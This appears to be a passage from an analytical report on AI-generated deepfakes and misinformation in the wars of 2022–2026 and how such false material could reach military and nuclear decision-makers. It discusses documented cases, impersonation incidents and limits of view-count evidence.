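odds after = odds before × (chance of seeing the evidence if an attack is coming ÷ chance of seeing it if none is coming)

If software would write the same invasion story whether or not an invasion was coming, the likelihood ratio is one and the story should not change the estimated odds. A hundred such stories should not change them either. If 30 of 100 generated futures end in nuclear war, that does not make the probability 30 per cent, because the figure depends on the model, its instructions and the country it was asked to imagine. The benchmark's results suggest that an American staff using the tested models to play North Korea would see nuclear threats about three times as often as if the models played the United States in the same position.

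A small shift in belief can change a decision when the belief is near a threshold. In the earlier example, a leader should act on a warning when the probability of attack exceeds 0.5. If the evidence supports 0.4 but a persuasive scenario raises the leader's private estimate to 0.55, the leader would act on the warning even though the scenario added no information.

Researchers disagree about whether such software would overestimate or underestimate the chance of war. A language model trained on books and articles about crises may overestimate that chance, because they dwell on escalation and crises that fade away leave less to write about. CSIS, by contrast, expects systems trained on records of past events to underestimate it. Both views could be right, since they concern software trained on different material.

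Prediction is also a weaker use of these tools than finding or counting things. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) compare it with predicting the toss of a fair coin. Past tosses can show that heads comes up half the time, but they can't reveal the next toss. Weather forecasters have well-understood physical laws and vast records, yet they can forecast only about a week ahead. An enemy leader's next move follows no such laws, and the leader may be trying to deceive. Probasco and colleagues therefore want commanders to give predictions extra scrutiny unless they rest on physics, such as where a ballistic missile will land.

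Scenarios can also correct the opposite mistake of overlooking a real threat. Before Pearl Harbor, American officials had signs of a coming attack but did not expect it there, and a well-argued scenario might have made them reconsider. Software can write a peaceful explanation of a troop movement as quickly as a hostile one. Leaders who read both, with a note of what evidence would distinguish them, know what to check. If they see only the hostile explanation five minutes before a deadline, they have a reason to act but no time to verify it.

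## Automated misinformation and deepfakes in recent wars

AI has made it easy to create convincing pictures for false war stories, so the reports that reach leaders in a crisis may describe events that never happened. Misinformation is false or misleading material, whatever the intent, and disinformation is misinformation that people spread to deceive. Automated misinformation is misinformation that software produces or spreads at scale. It reached millions of people in the wars between 2022 and 2026, but no public evidence shows that it changed a military decision.

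### Kinds of false material

Early in the 2026 war, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have attacked the American aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. The United States said the attack had failed and the ship was undamaged. Social media users nevertheless shared several pictures of a burning ship:

- One clip apparently came from the video game Arma 3. According to benborges.xyz's *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Aircraft Carrier Abraham Lincoln On Fire* (2026), a copy of a fact check by the American site Lead Stories, it had already accompanied a similar false claim in June 2025.
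- Another clip showed a real fire aboard a different ship, USS Bonhomme Richard, in 2020, according to MEAWW's *Is the video showing USS Abraham Lincoln on fire after Iranian attack*.
- Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, traced a still image to Google's AI tools, partly from the diamond-shaped watermark in its corner.
- An AI-generated video of a burning carrier had been online since at least March when people reposted it in September as a new attack in the Sea of Oman, as Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack* (2026) found.

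The Google image and the Sea of Oman video are deepfakes, while the game clip and the images of the Bonhomme Richard fire are existing footage with false captions. The categories can overlap, because an AI fake reposted months later is also old footage.

People sometimes use AI to alter pictures of real events. *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* (Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick, 2026) describes a widely published photograph of an American pilot kneeling before a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet. In the picture, the pilot has only four fingers on each hand, and the file contains Google's invisible AI watermark. But a video and satellite imagery support the scene, and an earlier, blurry copy of the photograph appears to be real, so somebody probably used AI to sharpen it. An altered picture of a real fire near Erbil airport in Iraq also showed far more flame and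 smoke than the original. A detector may therefore correctly flag a picture as altered by AI even though the event it shows happened.

Language models can also write false articles, posts and comments. Such text lacks the visual clues that can expose a fake image, such as a watermark or a missing finger. The best-known counts of wartime fakes exclude it because they cover only images and video.

Automated accounts can spread true or false material. The Times of Israel's *Report claims to expose Iran-backed bots targeting UK that went dark* describes a study by Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells tools for detecting fake accounts. Cyabra judged about 26 per cent of 5,083 accounts discussing Scottish independence on X to be fake. The suspected network stopped posting for 16 days during Iran's war with Israel in June 2025, which is good circumstantial evidence that somebody in Iran was running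 it. Real people also spread fakes, and Full Fact (2026) found that the British MP Zarah Sultana had shared a fake image of a funeral for Iranian schoolchildren killed in a missile strike.

### What AI changed

Most fakes about Ukraine in 2022 were crude. Dale (2026), in *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops*, recalls photoshopped pictures and mislabelled clips from games, films and earlier events. Someone reusing an old clip has to find one that roughly fits the story, but an AI generator lets them make the scene they want, such as Iranian troops holding American special forces at gunpoint. According to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*, almost anyone can now do this for little or no money.

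AI-generated content costs little to make, so people can publish many attempts when they can't predict which will spread. Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) describes an account that claimed to be in Los Angeles but that Cyabra placed in Iran. Its 44 posts received 3.3 million views. One video accounted for 2.9 million of these, and the other 43 posts averaged about 9,000 each. Some captions appeared to include the instructions given to the video generator.

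AI also makes it easier to address foreign audiences. Cyabra found that much of the material about American carriers was in Spanish. Propagandists have long translated their messages, but they no longer need a speaker or voice actor for every language.

Makers of fake videos can also adapt scenes to a particular audience. Several fake videos of attacks on Dubai imitated Western travel vloggers filming the destruction. Cyabra's *How Iran Uses AI-Generated Content to Manufacture the Illusion* (2026) describes videos of flag-draped coffins and grieving American families, which it says were meant to weaken American support for the war. The company attributes more than 40 million views to 47 fake accounts that spread them.

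False material can also follow real events quickly. On 1 March 2026, US Central Command released footage of strikes on Iranian warplanes parked on a runway. Pro-Iranian accounts soon posted videos that appeared to show Iranians painting aircraft shapes on the tarmac, and claimed that the Americans had bombed decoys. AI helped create these videos because no real footage of the painting existed. When old footage of an explosion fits the false story, adding a new caption can be just as quick.

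### Zelensky's false surrender, March 2022

On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers put a deepfake video on the website of the television station Ukraine 24. It showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. A similar message ran across the station's live broadcast, and copies of the video spread on Telegram, Russian social media and Western platforms. Nobody has publicly established who made the video.

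The video was poorly made. Zelensky's head did not fit his body well, and the voice sounded too deep. Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might release a deepfake of this kind. Zelensky soon posted a genuine video rejecting the message, and Facebook, YouTube and Twitter removed copies of the fake. The removals make its total audience hard to estimate, but no Ukrainian unit is known to have surrendered because of the video.

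The fake surrender announcement was the most direct attempt in these wars to change what soldiers did, and it failed in conditions that favoured Ukraine. The public expected a fake, this one looked wrong, and the president was free to respond. Soldiers also take orders from their commanders, so a surrender announced on a website would have surprised them. The episode is weaker evidence of what would happen if a convincing fake were released while a leader was in hiding and communications were down.

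### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India struck sites in Pakistan on 7 May 2025, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. The two nuclear powers fought with aircraft, missiles and drones until a ceasefire on 10 May. During the fighting, people shared an altered video in which Pakistan's chief military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, seemed to admit the loss of two fighter jets. The investigative group Bellingcat traced it to footage of an older press conference. The fake had about 700,000 views on X before users attached a correction, and several Indian news outlets reported it as real.

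A faked admission of losses by a named officer is more useful to a propagandist than footage of a generic explosion, because journalists treat such statements as evidence. But much of the false material in the conflict between India and Pakistan did not need AI. A Pakistani government account shared a clip from the video game Arma 3 as if it showed the fighting. Indian television channels reported that India's navy had destroyed the port of Karachi, which it had not attacked, and illustrated the story with unrelated footage.

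Also, in a speech to Pakistan's Senate after the ceasefire, Deputy Prime Minister Ishaq Dar quoted praise for the air force from a fabricated front page of the British *Daily Telegraph*. He was celebrating a battle that had already ended, so the quotation could not have influenced how Pakistan fought. No public account attributes a strike or the ceasefire to any of these fakes.

### Israel and Iran, June 2025

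The 12-day war between Israel and Iran, which began on 13 June 2025, was the first in which realistic AI video featured prominently in the misinformation. Google had released its Veo 3 video generator the month before. The Tehran Times, an Iranian state-aligned newspaper, posted a video on X that claimed to show a missile striking Tel Aviv. The Veo watermark was still visible at the bottom, according to Al-Monitor's *Tech-fueled misinformation distorts Iran-Israel fighting* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that Iranian state television also broadcast AI-generated images of Israeli F-35s that Iran had supposedly shot down.

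Supporters of Israel used the same tools, sharing synthetic videos of pro-Israeli protests in Tehran as evidence of dissent, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Carnegie also lists footage of the Israeli strike on Tehran's Evin prison as an example of such content. The strike was real, and the footage appeared on social media within an hour of it. Sky News and the BBC both shared the clip. Its early appearance helped it spread because news organisations wanted pictures before they had time to examine them.

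NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sources, tracked the claims that accompanied such pictures. *Iranian State-Affiliated False Claims Tracker* (Sadeghi, Howard and Lin, 2025) identified 26 false claims on 78 websites by 26 June. Iranian outlets began making false claims within hours of the first Israeli strikes, mostly describing Israel's attack as a failure and Iran's retaliation as a success. The published accounts do not report that either government changed its operations because of these claims.

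### The Iran war of 2026

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the same methods returned on a larger scale. York (2026) cites Clemson University researchers who found dozens of affiliated accounts active within 24 hours. By 4 March, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify thought the war might already have broken the record for the number of viral AI fakes, according to the European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines*.

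The New York Times investigation *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online* (Thompson and Cardia, 2026) identified more than 110 distinct AI-generated images and videos from the first two weeks of the war. The fakes showed Israelis cowering as explosions tore through Tel Aviv, Iranians mourning their dead, missiles hitting American warships, and American troops protesting against the war. Together they reached millions of people. According to The Decoder, real combat footage is usually filmed from a distance and at night, while many of the fakes resembled action films, with mushroom clouds and glowing missiles.

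Some of the material came through official or professional channels. Tuquero (2026) reports that Iran's state-affiliated outlets released AI-generated images, and the Tehran Times published a fake satellite picture of a damaged American base. In Germany, *Der Spiegel* removed several photographs that were very likely AI-generated. They had reached German image databases from the agency SalamPix through the French agency Abaca Press. An Iranian photographer admitted supplying images from a Revolutionary Guards platform without labelling them. A newspaper that trusts its picture agency may never see the original post that would make it suspicious.

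According to Cyabra, pro-Iranian content drew more than 145 million views and 9.4 million engagements, such as likes and shares, in the first week. TikTok accounted for 72 per cent of the views. The company also found identical videos and captions across many accounts, and bursts of posts, including one of 1,191 around 11:00 UTC on 5 March. These patterns support its claim that part of the campaign was coordinated.

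According to The Decoder, Cyabra found that most AI fakes served Iran. However, Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* says that the company analysed content promoting pro-Iranian narratives. A sample chosen that way cannot show what share of AI fakes favoured Iran.

NewsGuard's *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center* (Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for the same conclusion. NewsGuard had counted 169 false claims by 13 November and found them overwhelmingly pro-Iranian. Few of the first 50 came from Iranian state media, so a claim that helped Iran was not necessarily made on its behalf. Dale also found it hard to establish why people made many of the fakes, and suggests that some may have wanted only views and the money they can bring. The pro-Iranian imbalance is unsurprising, because the United States had real footage of its strikes to publish, while Iran's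 supporters had fewer real victories to film.

Global Times' *Behind gunfire and bloodshed, how is the Middle East situation being turned* (2026) says the White House also posted AI-generated videos, some of which combined footage of American airstrikes with popular short-video effects. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in embarrassing Washington, and it attributes the claim only to unnamed reports.

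On 15 November, President Trump posted an AI-generated video of American troops kneeling in prayer beside two transport aircraft. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump's AI-Generated Video of Praying Troops Called 'Absolutely Sickening'*, the video had appeared on TikTok in April with an AI label that was missing from Trump's version. Critics mainly objected that it insulted troops on long deployments. The video did not show an invented battle, but a viewer could easily have mistaken it for real footage.

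### How investigators find fakes and count views

The New York Times figure of 110 counts distinct items that reporters found, so the real number was at least that high. It does not include every copy or measure how much false material was made without AI. Investigators also find some fakes more easily than others. A visible Veo logo or Google's hidden watermark can quickly show that an item is AI-made, while a picture from a tool without a watermark may go unnoticed. Popular posts also attract more scrutiny than those sent to small private groups.

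Counts also depend on how many claims an organisation can check. The Quint's *How AI Is Reshaping the Future of Warfare* reports that NewsGuard identified 50 false claims in the first 25 days, or two a day. It identified the next 119 over about 234 days, or roughly one every two days. People may have invented fewer stories as the war slowed, or analysts may have turned to other subjects.

View counts are a poor measure of how many people a fake deceived. One person can watch a video several times, scroll past it without paying attention, or recognise it as a fake and share it as a joke. Views are also concentrated in a few posts. Cyabra shows three TikTok videos, all from one account, with seven million, five million and 1.1 million views. Together they make up 9 per cent of the 145 million views, although the company counted more than 37,000 pieces of content.

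Cyabra credits content from fake accounts with over 18 million "potential views", an estimate of how many people might have seen it. Even if all of these views were real, they would equal only about 12 per cent of the 145 million, so most of the audience probably came through accounts that Cyabra had not identified as fake. According to Cyabra's *How Iran used AI to fight a war online*, 19 per cent of the accounts it analysed were inauthentic. These numbers are hard to reconcile with its statement that the campaign did not spread organically. Coordinated accounts may have started many of the stories, but ordinary users seem to have done much to spread them.

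A figure of 224 million views raises similar doubts. The Times of Israel attributes that many views to the fake accounts that stopped posting in June 2025. CSIS's *Tapping into America’s Distaste for Forever Wars* gives the same figure for Iranian narratives after the strikes on Iran that year, along with 126,000 engagements. That is about one engagement for every 1,800 views, compared with one for every 15 in Cyabra's data from 2026. The gap is so large that the 224 million were most likely also potential views.

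### How much of the false material AI made

Published estimates of AI's share of misinformation range from 1.5 per cent to nearly half, mostly because they measure different things. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* examined Community Notes, the corrections that X users propose for posts they consider misleading. The Jerusalem Post reports a study of false content that, judging by its examples, concerned the June 2025 war. The Quint, an Indian news site, counted claims its own fact-checkers had investigated.

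| Material examined | AI share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Notes on X around the 2024 US election, all subjects | 1.5% | Brookings |
| False content, apparently from the June 2025 war | about 20% | The Jerusalem Post |
| Notes on X in early 2026, all subjects | 7–8% | Brookings |
| Claims checked by day 26 of the 2026 war | nearly 50% | The Quint |

In the Brookings figures, the share of notes on X that mentioned AI rose about fivefold, from 1.5 per cent around the 2024 election to 7 or 8 per cent in early 2026. The notes covered every subject, so the figures do not measure AI's share of false war posts. The search also counted any note that contained words such as "bot" or "Claude", and a user who mentions AI may be wrong about the picture. Even with these limits, an increase this large on the same measure is hard to dismiss.

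The Quint's share may overstate how common AI is among false posts, because fact-checkers choose what to check. Suppose 100 of 1,000 false posts contain AI-generated visuals and the other 900 use old footage. If a team checks 80 per cent of the AI posts, because they are new and dramatic, and 10 per cent of the rest, it publishes 80 checks of AI material and 90 of old footage. AI then appears in 47 per cent of its checks but only 10 per cent of the false posts. The share could also understate AI use, because a reverse image search often finds the source of an old photograph, while a good AI fake may leave nothing to find.

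### Old footage and the evidence on persuasion

Sceptics argue that most false content still consists of old footage. The study in The Jerusalem Post found that four-fifths of the false content it examined was not AI-generated, though its sample may not be representative. On the night of the American strikes in June 2025, an X user presented footage of a large fire as new and from Iran. PolitiFact traced it to a Ukrainian attack on Russia in 2024. The practice continued in 2026, when the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2026), a network that includes fact-checkers, found old, unrelated photographs presented as destruction in Tel Aviv, Dubai and Riyadh. That October, Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’ includes fake and old* (2026) identified clips from Lebanon and Gaza alongside fake ones in a single video.

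A false claim may spread widely without a picture. Ali Larijani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, wrote on X in early March that the war had killed more than 500 American troops. ASL19's *A War of Narratives Powered by AI* (2026) found that he offered no evidence, but that accounts close to the Iranian government repeated the claim widely. In mid-November, after more than eight months of war, CBS put the number of American dead at at least 23. Larijani's position probably gave the claim more weight than an anonymous video could have.

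AI does seem to account for a growing share of false war images. NewsGuard says that false claims about the 2026 war moved from misrepresented photographs and videos to AI-generated images. The Quint's fact-checkers, who had also covered Ukraine and Gaza, noticed fewer old clips than in those wars. The sceptics' case is weaker for this war than for the earlier ones. But neither observation gives a reliable total, so AI-generated images may have been either a majority or a minority of the false pictures by late 2026.

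Evidence that fakes persuade people is scarcer. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN that people believe the fakes and amplify them. Belief is harder to observe than sharing. Brookings suggests that Iran's supporters hoped to erode American support for the war. If that support fell, casualties, petrol prices or accurate reporting might equally be the cause, and nobody can separate their effects from those of the fakes by counting views.

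Researchers could run a stronger test by asking the same people about the war before and after they saw a fake, and comparing them with similar people who had not seen it. They could also have studied the 16 days in which the suspected Iranian accounts stopped posting about Scotland. If the accounts had been persuading many Scots, opinion might have changed during the silence and again when posting resumed. Cyabra used the gap as evidence of who controlled the accounts, rather than to measure their influence.

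### Whether a fake changed a military decision

There is no publicly documented case of a fake changing a military decision in these four conflicts. The fake Zelensky video was meant to change one, but Ukrainian forces kept fighting. The fakes of May 2025 misled broadcasters and, after the fighting, a deputy prime minister. Investigators of the two wars with Iran have traced false material to newspapers, state television and politicians' accounts, but have not linked it to an order to attack, hold fire or move forces.

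Trump's account of the burning carrier is the nearest known case. On 16 March 2026 he said he had called "the General" to ask why the Abraham Lincoln looked as if it was burning down. According to Anews' *Trump claims videos of burning USS ship, Middle East buildings are AI-generated* (2026), he said the general replied, "Not a bullet was ever fired at it, sir." Trump is the only source for the conversation, and he did not say he gave or withheld any order because of the footage. If his account is accurate, false footage caught the attention of a commander-in-chief during a war, and he had to telephone a general to learn that it was false. The footage was easy to check because the ship was American and its crew could report its condition.

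The absence of a documented case is only moderate evidence that none occurred. Governments rarely publish what their leaders saw before a decision, and officials deceived by a fake have good reason to keep quiet. Some details of the NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980 emerged through documents declassified decades later, and comparable records from these wars remain secret.

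## How false material reaches decision-makers

A fake can affect a military decision only if it influences a leader or someone who advises one, no matter how many people watch it. The fake may appear on the leader's own phone or television, lead the public or parliament to demand action, or enter an intelligence report that draws on public material. Someone may also impersonate an official or commander and contact the leader directly. False data can enter the AI systems that summarise intelligence or help warn of threats.

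| Case | Route | AI involved | What the target did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Pakistan's president, 2008 | Impersonation | No | Pakistan put its air force on its highest alert |
| False story about Israel, 2016 | Own screen | No sign of it | Pakistan's defence minister made a nuclear threat |
| Video call to Senator Ben Cardin, 2024 | Impersonation | Yes, apparently | Ended the call and had it checked |
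| Imitation of Marco Rubio, 2025 | Impersonation | Yes | No known disclosure of secrets |
| Footage of a burning US carrier, 2026 | Own screen | Probably | President Trump says he phoned a general |

The strongest reactions in the table, a military alert and a nuclear threat, followed deceptions that did not need AI.

### The leader's own screen

A leader may see a false report on a phone or television before any analyst has examined it. A platform may have labelled it, or an aide may object, but often the only safeguard is the leader's willingness to ask someone who knows whether it is true.

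In December 2016 Khawaja Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, responded to a false online story, apparently without asking anyone whether it was true. In the story, Israel's defence minister threatened a nuclear attack if Pakistan sent troops to Syria. Asif replied on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too", according to NDTV's *Pak Defence Minister Reads Fake News, Threatens Israel With Nuke Strike*. A quick search would have raised doubts, because the story attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon, who had left office in May, as Geo News (2016) pointed out.

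Israel's defence ministry replied that the report was entirely false. The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat* describes criticism of Asif at home, but no public account mentions any movement of forces. An analyst at the security company FireEye later linked the website, AWD News, to an Iranian influence operation, according to The Express Tribune's *Iranian fake news website provoked Khawaja Asif to threaten Israel*. The story may have been deliberate disinformation, although the link does not show that Asif was the intended target.

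Trump says he checked whether footage of the USS Abraham Lincoln on fire was real when he saw it in March 2026. Yeni Safak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier* quotes him as calling the episode his "first glimpse of AI and what they've done with it". He may have been wrong that AI was used. PolitiFact found that the deck markings in one clip did not match photographs of the real ship, but another clip was old footage that may have come from a video game. Nobody has established which clip Trump saw.

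Trump also rejected evidence that was probably real. In a post preserved by the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, he wrote that Iran's "Kamikaze Boats" did not exist. But The Express Tribune's *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation* cites images from near Basra, Iraq, that appear to show explosive-laden Iranian boats attacking two fuel tankers. The attack killed at least one crew member.

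AI Frontiers claims that deepfakes and automated information campaigns have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. It adds that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to and promoted AI-generated imagery online, but names no incidents. The claim about American leaders is well supported. Trump's account of the carrier is one example, and Tuquero reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also discussed the fake footage at a press briefing on 19 March. In July 2026, Trump also posted AI images of strikes on Iran amid reports that the United States had paused its escalation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Trump Pushes 'Trump 2028' With AI War Art* (2026).

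In August Trump posted an AI-generated video of an exploding oil port with the caption "Kharg Island being blown to smithereens". Kharg handles about 90 per cent of Iran's oil exports. indy100's *People think Trump actually believes his latest AI slop* says it was unclear at the time whether American forces had hit the island, and that the White House and Pentagon did not immediately answer questions from Reuters. Some social media users guessed that Trump thought the scene was real, but a president may share a video he knows is fake in order to boast or threaten.

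The evidence for the Pakistani half of the claim is thin. The closest match is Ishaq Dar, who is not a head of state but the deputy prime minister. He quoted a fabricated *Daily Telegraph* front page to the Senate in May 2025. Some press reports called the page AI-generated, though anyone could have made it with ordinary editing software. The best evidence for the broader claim that AI tools have misled the leader of a nuclear power is Trump's own story, in which one telephone call corrected the mistake.

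### Pressure from the public and parliament

A fake can affect a leader who knows it is false. If voters believe an enemy has killed hundreds of their soldiers, a government that waits may lose political support even when its own records show no deaths.

The earlier threshold calculation can include this price. There, q is the probability of an attack, W the cost of acting on a false alarm and L the loss from waiting through a real one. If waiting also carries a political cost P whether or not the alarm is real, acting looks better when

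q > (W − P) ÷ (W + L)

If W stays at 100 and L at 25, public anger that raises P from 0 to 20 lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.64.

Journalists and fact-checkers can weaken this pressure, as can members of parliament who ask for evidence before they demand retaliation. The government can publish its own evidence, but this may reveal how it gathers intelligence.

The India-Pakistan crisis of February 2019 is a well-documented case of online pressure on the leaders of two nuclear powers. A bombing in Kashmir had killed more than 40 Indian paramilitary police, and India responded with air strikes on what it called militant camps. Mishra, writing for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, describes how leaders on both sides used Twitter to rally support and then felt compelled to manage the public's expectations. She does not trace any military order to a particular false post,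 and much of the anger was about a real attack. Despite the pressure, Pakistan showed restraint by soon returning a captured Indian pilot.

*Retweets to Midnight* (Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas, 2020) imagines the Cuban missile crisis with social media. Private investigators find the Soviet missiles in commercial satellite images four days before President Kennedy actually learned of them, and the pictures alarm millions. When Kennedy overrules the military's recommendation to invade, angry officials leak the plan. He might then have lost much of the private deliberation that led to the blockade. The pictures and the leaked plan are genuine in this scenario, so true information could create the same pressure as a fake.

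The political scientist Kelly Greenhill, a contributor to the same volume, argues that rumours and fake news can limit leaders' options once someone has made public threats. Jablanski and colleagues are cautious about how far online falsehoods change opinion. Social media may only make existing views more visible, or harden them. That would still matter in a crisis, because a leader may respond to a loud minority as if it represented the whole country.

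### Public material in intelligence reports

Open-source intelligence is drawn from public material such as social media posts and commercial satellite images. If an analyst mistakes a fake for a real recording, a leader may read about it in a report that carries the authority of an intelligence service. The analyst can prevent this by finding the original post, a colleague can compare the recording with secret sources, and an adviser can ask where the claim came from.

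These checks work poorly when people lose track of a claim's origin. One false video might lead to a newspaper story, a diplomat's cable and a report from an allied service. An analyst who does not know that all three depend on the video will think three sources agree. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting.

Forged documents about Iraq's supposed purchase of uranium from Niger show how false material can reach decision-makers without AI or online posting. Italian intelligence passed their contents to the CIA, and a claim that Iraq was seeking African uranium appeared in the American intelligence estimate of October 2002. On 7 March 2003, after summaries had circulated between governments for more than a year, the International Atomic Energy Agency announced that the documents were not authentic. One letter bore the name of a minister who had been out of office for years. The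 United States invaded Iraq about two weeks after the announcement, for reasons that went well beyond uranium. British officials maintained that their own version of the claim had other support.

Officials can also come to believe false stories that their own side spreads. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist whose work Jablanski and colleagues summarise, examined claims from official Russian sources that the United States could convert missile defence sites in Poland and Romania to launch nuclear weapons at Russia's leaders. Jablanski and colleagues call the claims completely untrue, but say Russian arms control negotiators came to believe them and cited them as evidence of American treaty violations.

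Warnings about AI fakes contaminating intelligence rest largely on imagined cases. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) introduces three hypothetical scenarios by Lin in which AI contributes to nuclear escalation, partly by contaminating intelligence. An essay excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026) goes further, claiming that synthetic content shapes early assessments and crisis briefings, often with more impact than traditional intelligence. The public record of the wars from 2022 to 2026 does not support such a strong claim.

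In a real case from October 2022, Russia accused Ukraine of preparing a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Polina Sinovets argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Russia's campaign, which she says included deepfakes, risked a war between NATO and Russia. Western governments publicly rejected the accusation. Slovenia identified one piece of Russia's supposed evidence as an old photograph from the Slovenian nuclear waste agency, and international inspectors found no sign of the work Russia had described. Foreign governments and inspectors had days to check the claim.

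### Impersonating an official or commander

The most serious documented impersonation was an ordinary telephone call to President Asif Ali Zardari of Pakistan on 28 November 2008, two days after gunmen began attacking Mumbai. The caller claimed to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, and threatened military action. According to Dawn, the Pakistani newspaper that broke the story, presidential staff should have taken a message and a number, consulted the foreign ministry and the diplomatic mission, and called back. Because tension was high, senior staff skipped these steps and put the caller through.

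Pakistan's air force went to its highest alert, and fighters patrolled with live ammunition. The prime minister returned to the capital, and a security official spoke of moving tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian border. The Stimson Center's *The Unfinished Crisis* reports that American officials worried Pakistan might strike to pre-empt an Indian attack.

Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, at first could not reach Mukherjee and wondered whether he was avoiding her because India was preparing for war. When they spoke, he told her he would not be in Calcutta if he were preparing for war. The alarm lasted about 24 hours. An impostor, apparently the same man, also tried to reach Rice and President Bush, but American staff refused to connect him.

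The origin of the call is disputed. Pakistan's information minister said it came from a verified number at the Indian foreign ministry, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008) reports, while Indian officials hinted that someone had manipulated the caller ID. A year later, in Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war*, Pakistani investigators said that Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant held in a Pakistani jail, had made the call on a secret mobile phone. They said he had first telephoned Mukherjee's office posing as Zardari, and Indian officials had called back to verify his identity. If this account is right, India's attempt to check the first call made the later one look genuine.

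The hoax may not have been the only cause of the alarm. According to NDTV's *Post 26/11, Condoleezza panicked when she couldn't reach Pranab*, Rice wrote in her memoir that Mukherjee blamed a real conversation with Pakistan's foreign minister. Mukherjee had said that Pakistan was leaving India no choice but to go to war, and thought his counterpart had taken this the wrong way. Dawn had reported that both ministers described the conversation as cordial. But a diplomat confirmed the newspaper's account of the hoax to Reuters, in a story that RFE/RL carried, and a former White House official told the Stimson Center that the fake call "changed everything".

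Zardari had little chance of telling from the voice that the caller was not Mukherjee, who said the two had spoken only once, in May (The Financial Express, *India blasts Pakistan over hoax Mumbai call*, 2008). A cloned voice would make the same hoax possible between leaders who know each other well. Byman, Gao and colleagues warn in *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (2023) that nearly any participant in a war can now produce realistic audio and video of the other side's politicians and commanders. A leader could still guard against even a perfect imitation by hanging up and dialling a known number.

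In September 2024 Ben Cardin, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with an impostor posing as Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. The impostor had deceived Cardin's staff with an email, and on the call he looked and sounded like Kuleba, apparently through a live deepfake. He asked about the American election and whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. These questions were out of character for Kuleba and made Cardin suspicious, so the senator ended the call and alerted the State Department, which confirmed that the man was not Kuleba.

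In mid-2025 someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress. The Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes and nuclear weapons* presents this attempt to obtain information as evidence of how convincing voice scams have become. American officials told the Associated Press that the attempt failed and was not very sophisticated. However, the impostor reached people whom a secretary of state might plausibly contact.

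Impostors can also address soldiers or the public without contacting a leader. The false surrender video of Zelensky did this in 2022, and a 2023 deepfake led people to believe that President Vladimir Putin had interrupted state television to announce a full mobilisation. Getting a unit to open fire would usually be harder, because military orders travel through authenticated channels. In *Pyrite or Panic*, Wilde (2025) trusts institutional safeguards more than software that detects fakes. The 2008 case supports this view, since American staff stopped the caller by following a procedure.

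### False data in AI systems

Software that summarises intelligence can hide the origin of a fake. Suppose it processes 500 posts about an explosion, and 40 of them repeat the same false video. If the software treats those 40 as separate observations, its summary may describe dozens of witnesses who agree. An officer who reads only the summary will have no chance to notice anything odd about the video.

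Altered data can also mislead software that classifies images or signals. Mishra reports that former senior decision-makers discussed deepfakes in an exercise on nuclear decisions, and warns that false material in classified data feeds could severely damage leaders' ability to assess a crisis. NTI's *Deep Fakes and Dead Hands* describes a significant risk that AI in nuclear command systems would draw faulty conclusions from erroneous information, but adds that AI could also speed up early warning and describe an attack better. Engineers can test the software with false inputs, and analysts can insist on tracing its conclusions to the original data.

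Sources differ on how much AI is already in nuclear command systems. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into them. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* says that simpler forms of AI are already used in areas including early-warning sensors. Both statements can be true only if Shanahan was not counting these simpler forms. He considers AI almost certain to spread through neighbouring systems, such as those for conventional intelligence and surveillance.

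### Dumbacher's warning and the sensors

Dumbacher (2025) warns in the Foreign Affairs essay *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* that false material arriving by several of these routes could lead to nuclear war. She is a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. She describes a president who sees deepfakes on his phone and can legally order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone. If warning systems indicate an attack, he may have only minutes to judge it. Officials would try to verify the warning using satellite data, foreign leaders' statements, news reports and social media, so a fake could mislead both the president and his advisers.

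Dumbacher also fears that AI would misread warning data even if nobody tried to deceive it. Nobody has fired a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so engineers would have to train such a system on missile tests, space tracking and synthetic data. It might "hallucinate" an attack, and advisers who know a little about AI might trust it too much. This would be a reason to keep such software out of nuclear warning even if deepfakes did not exist.

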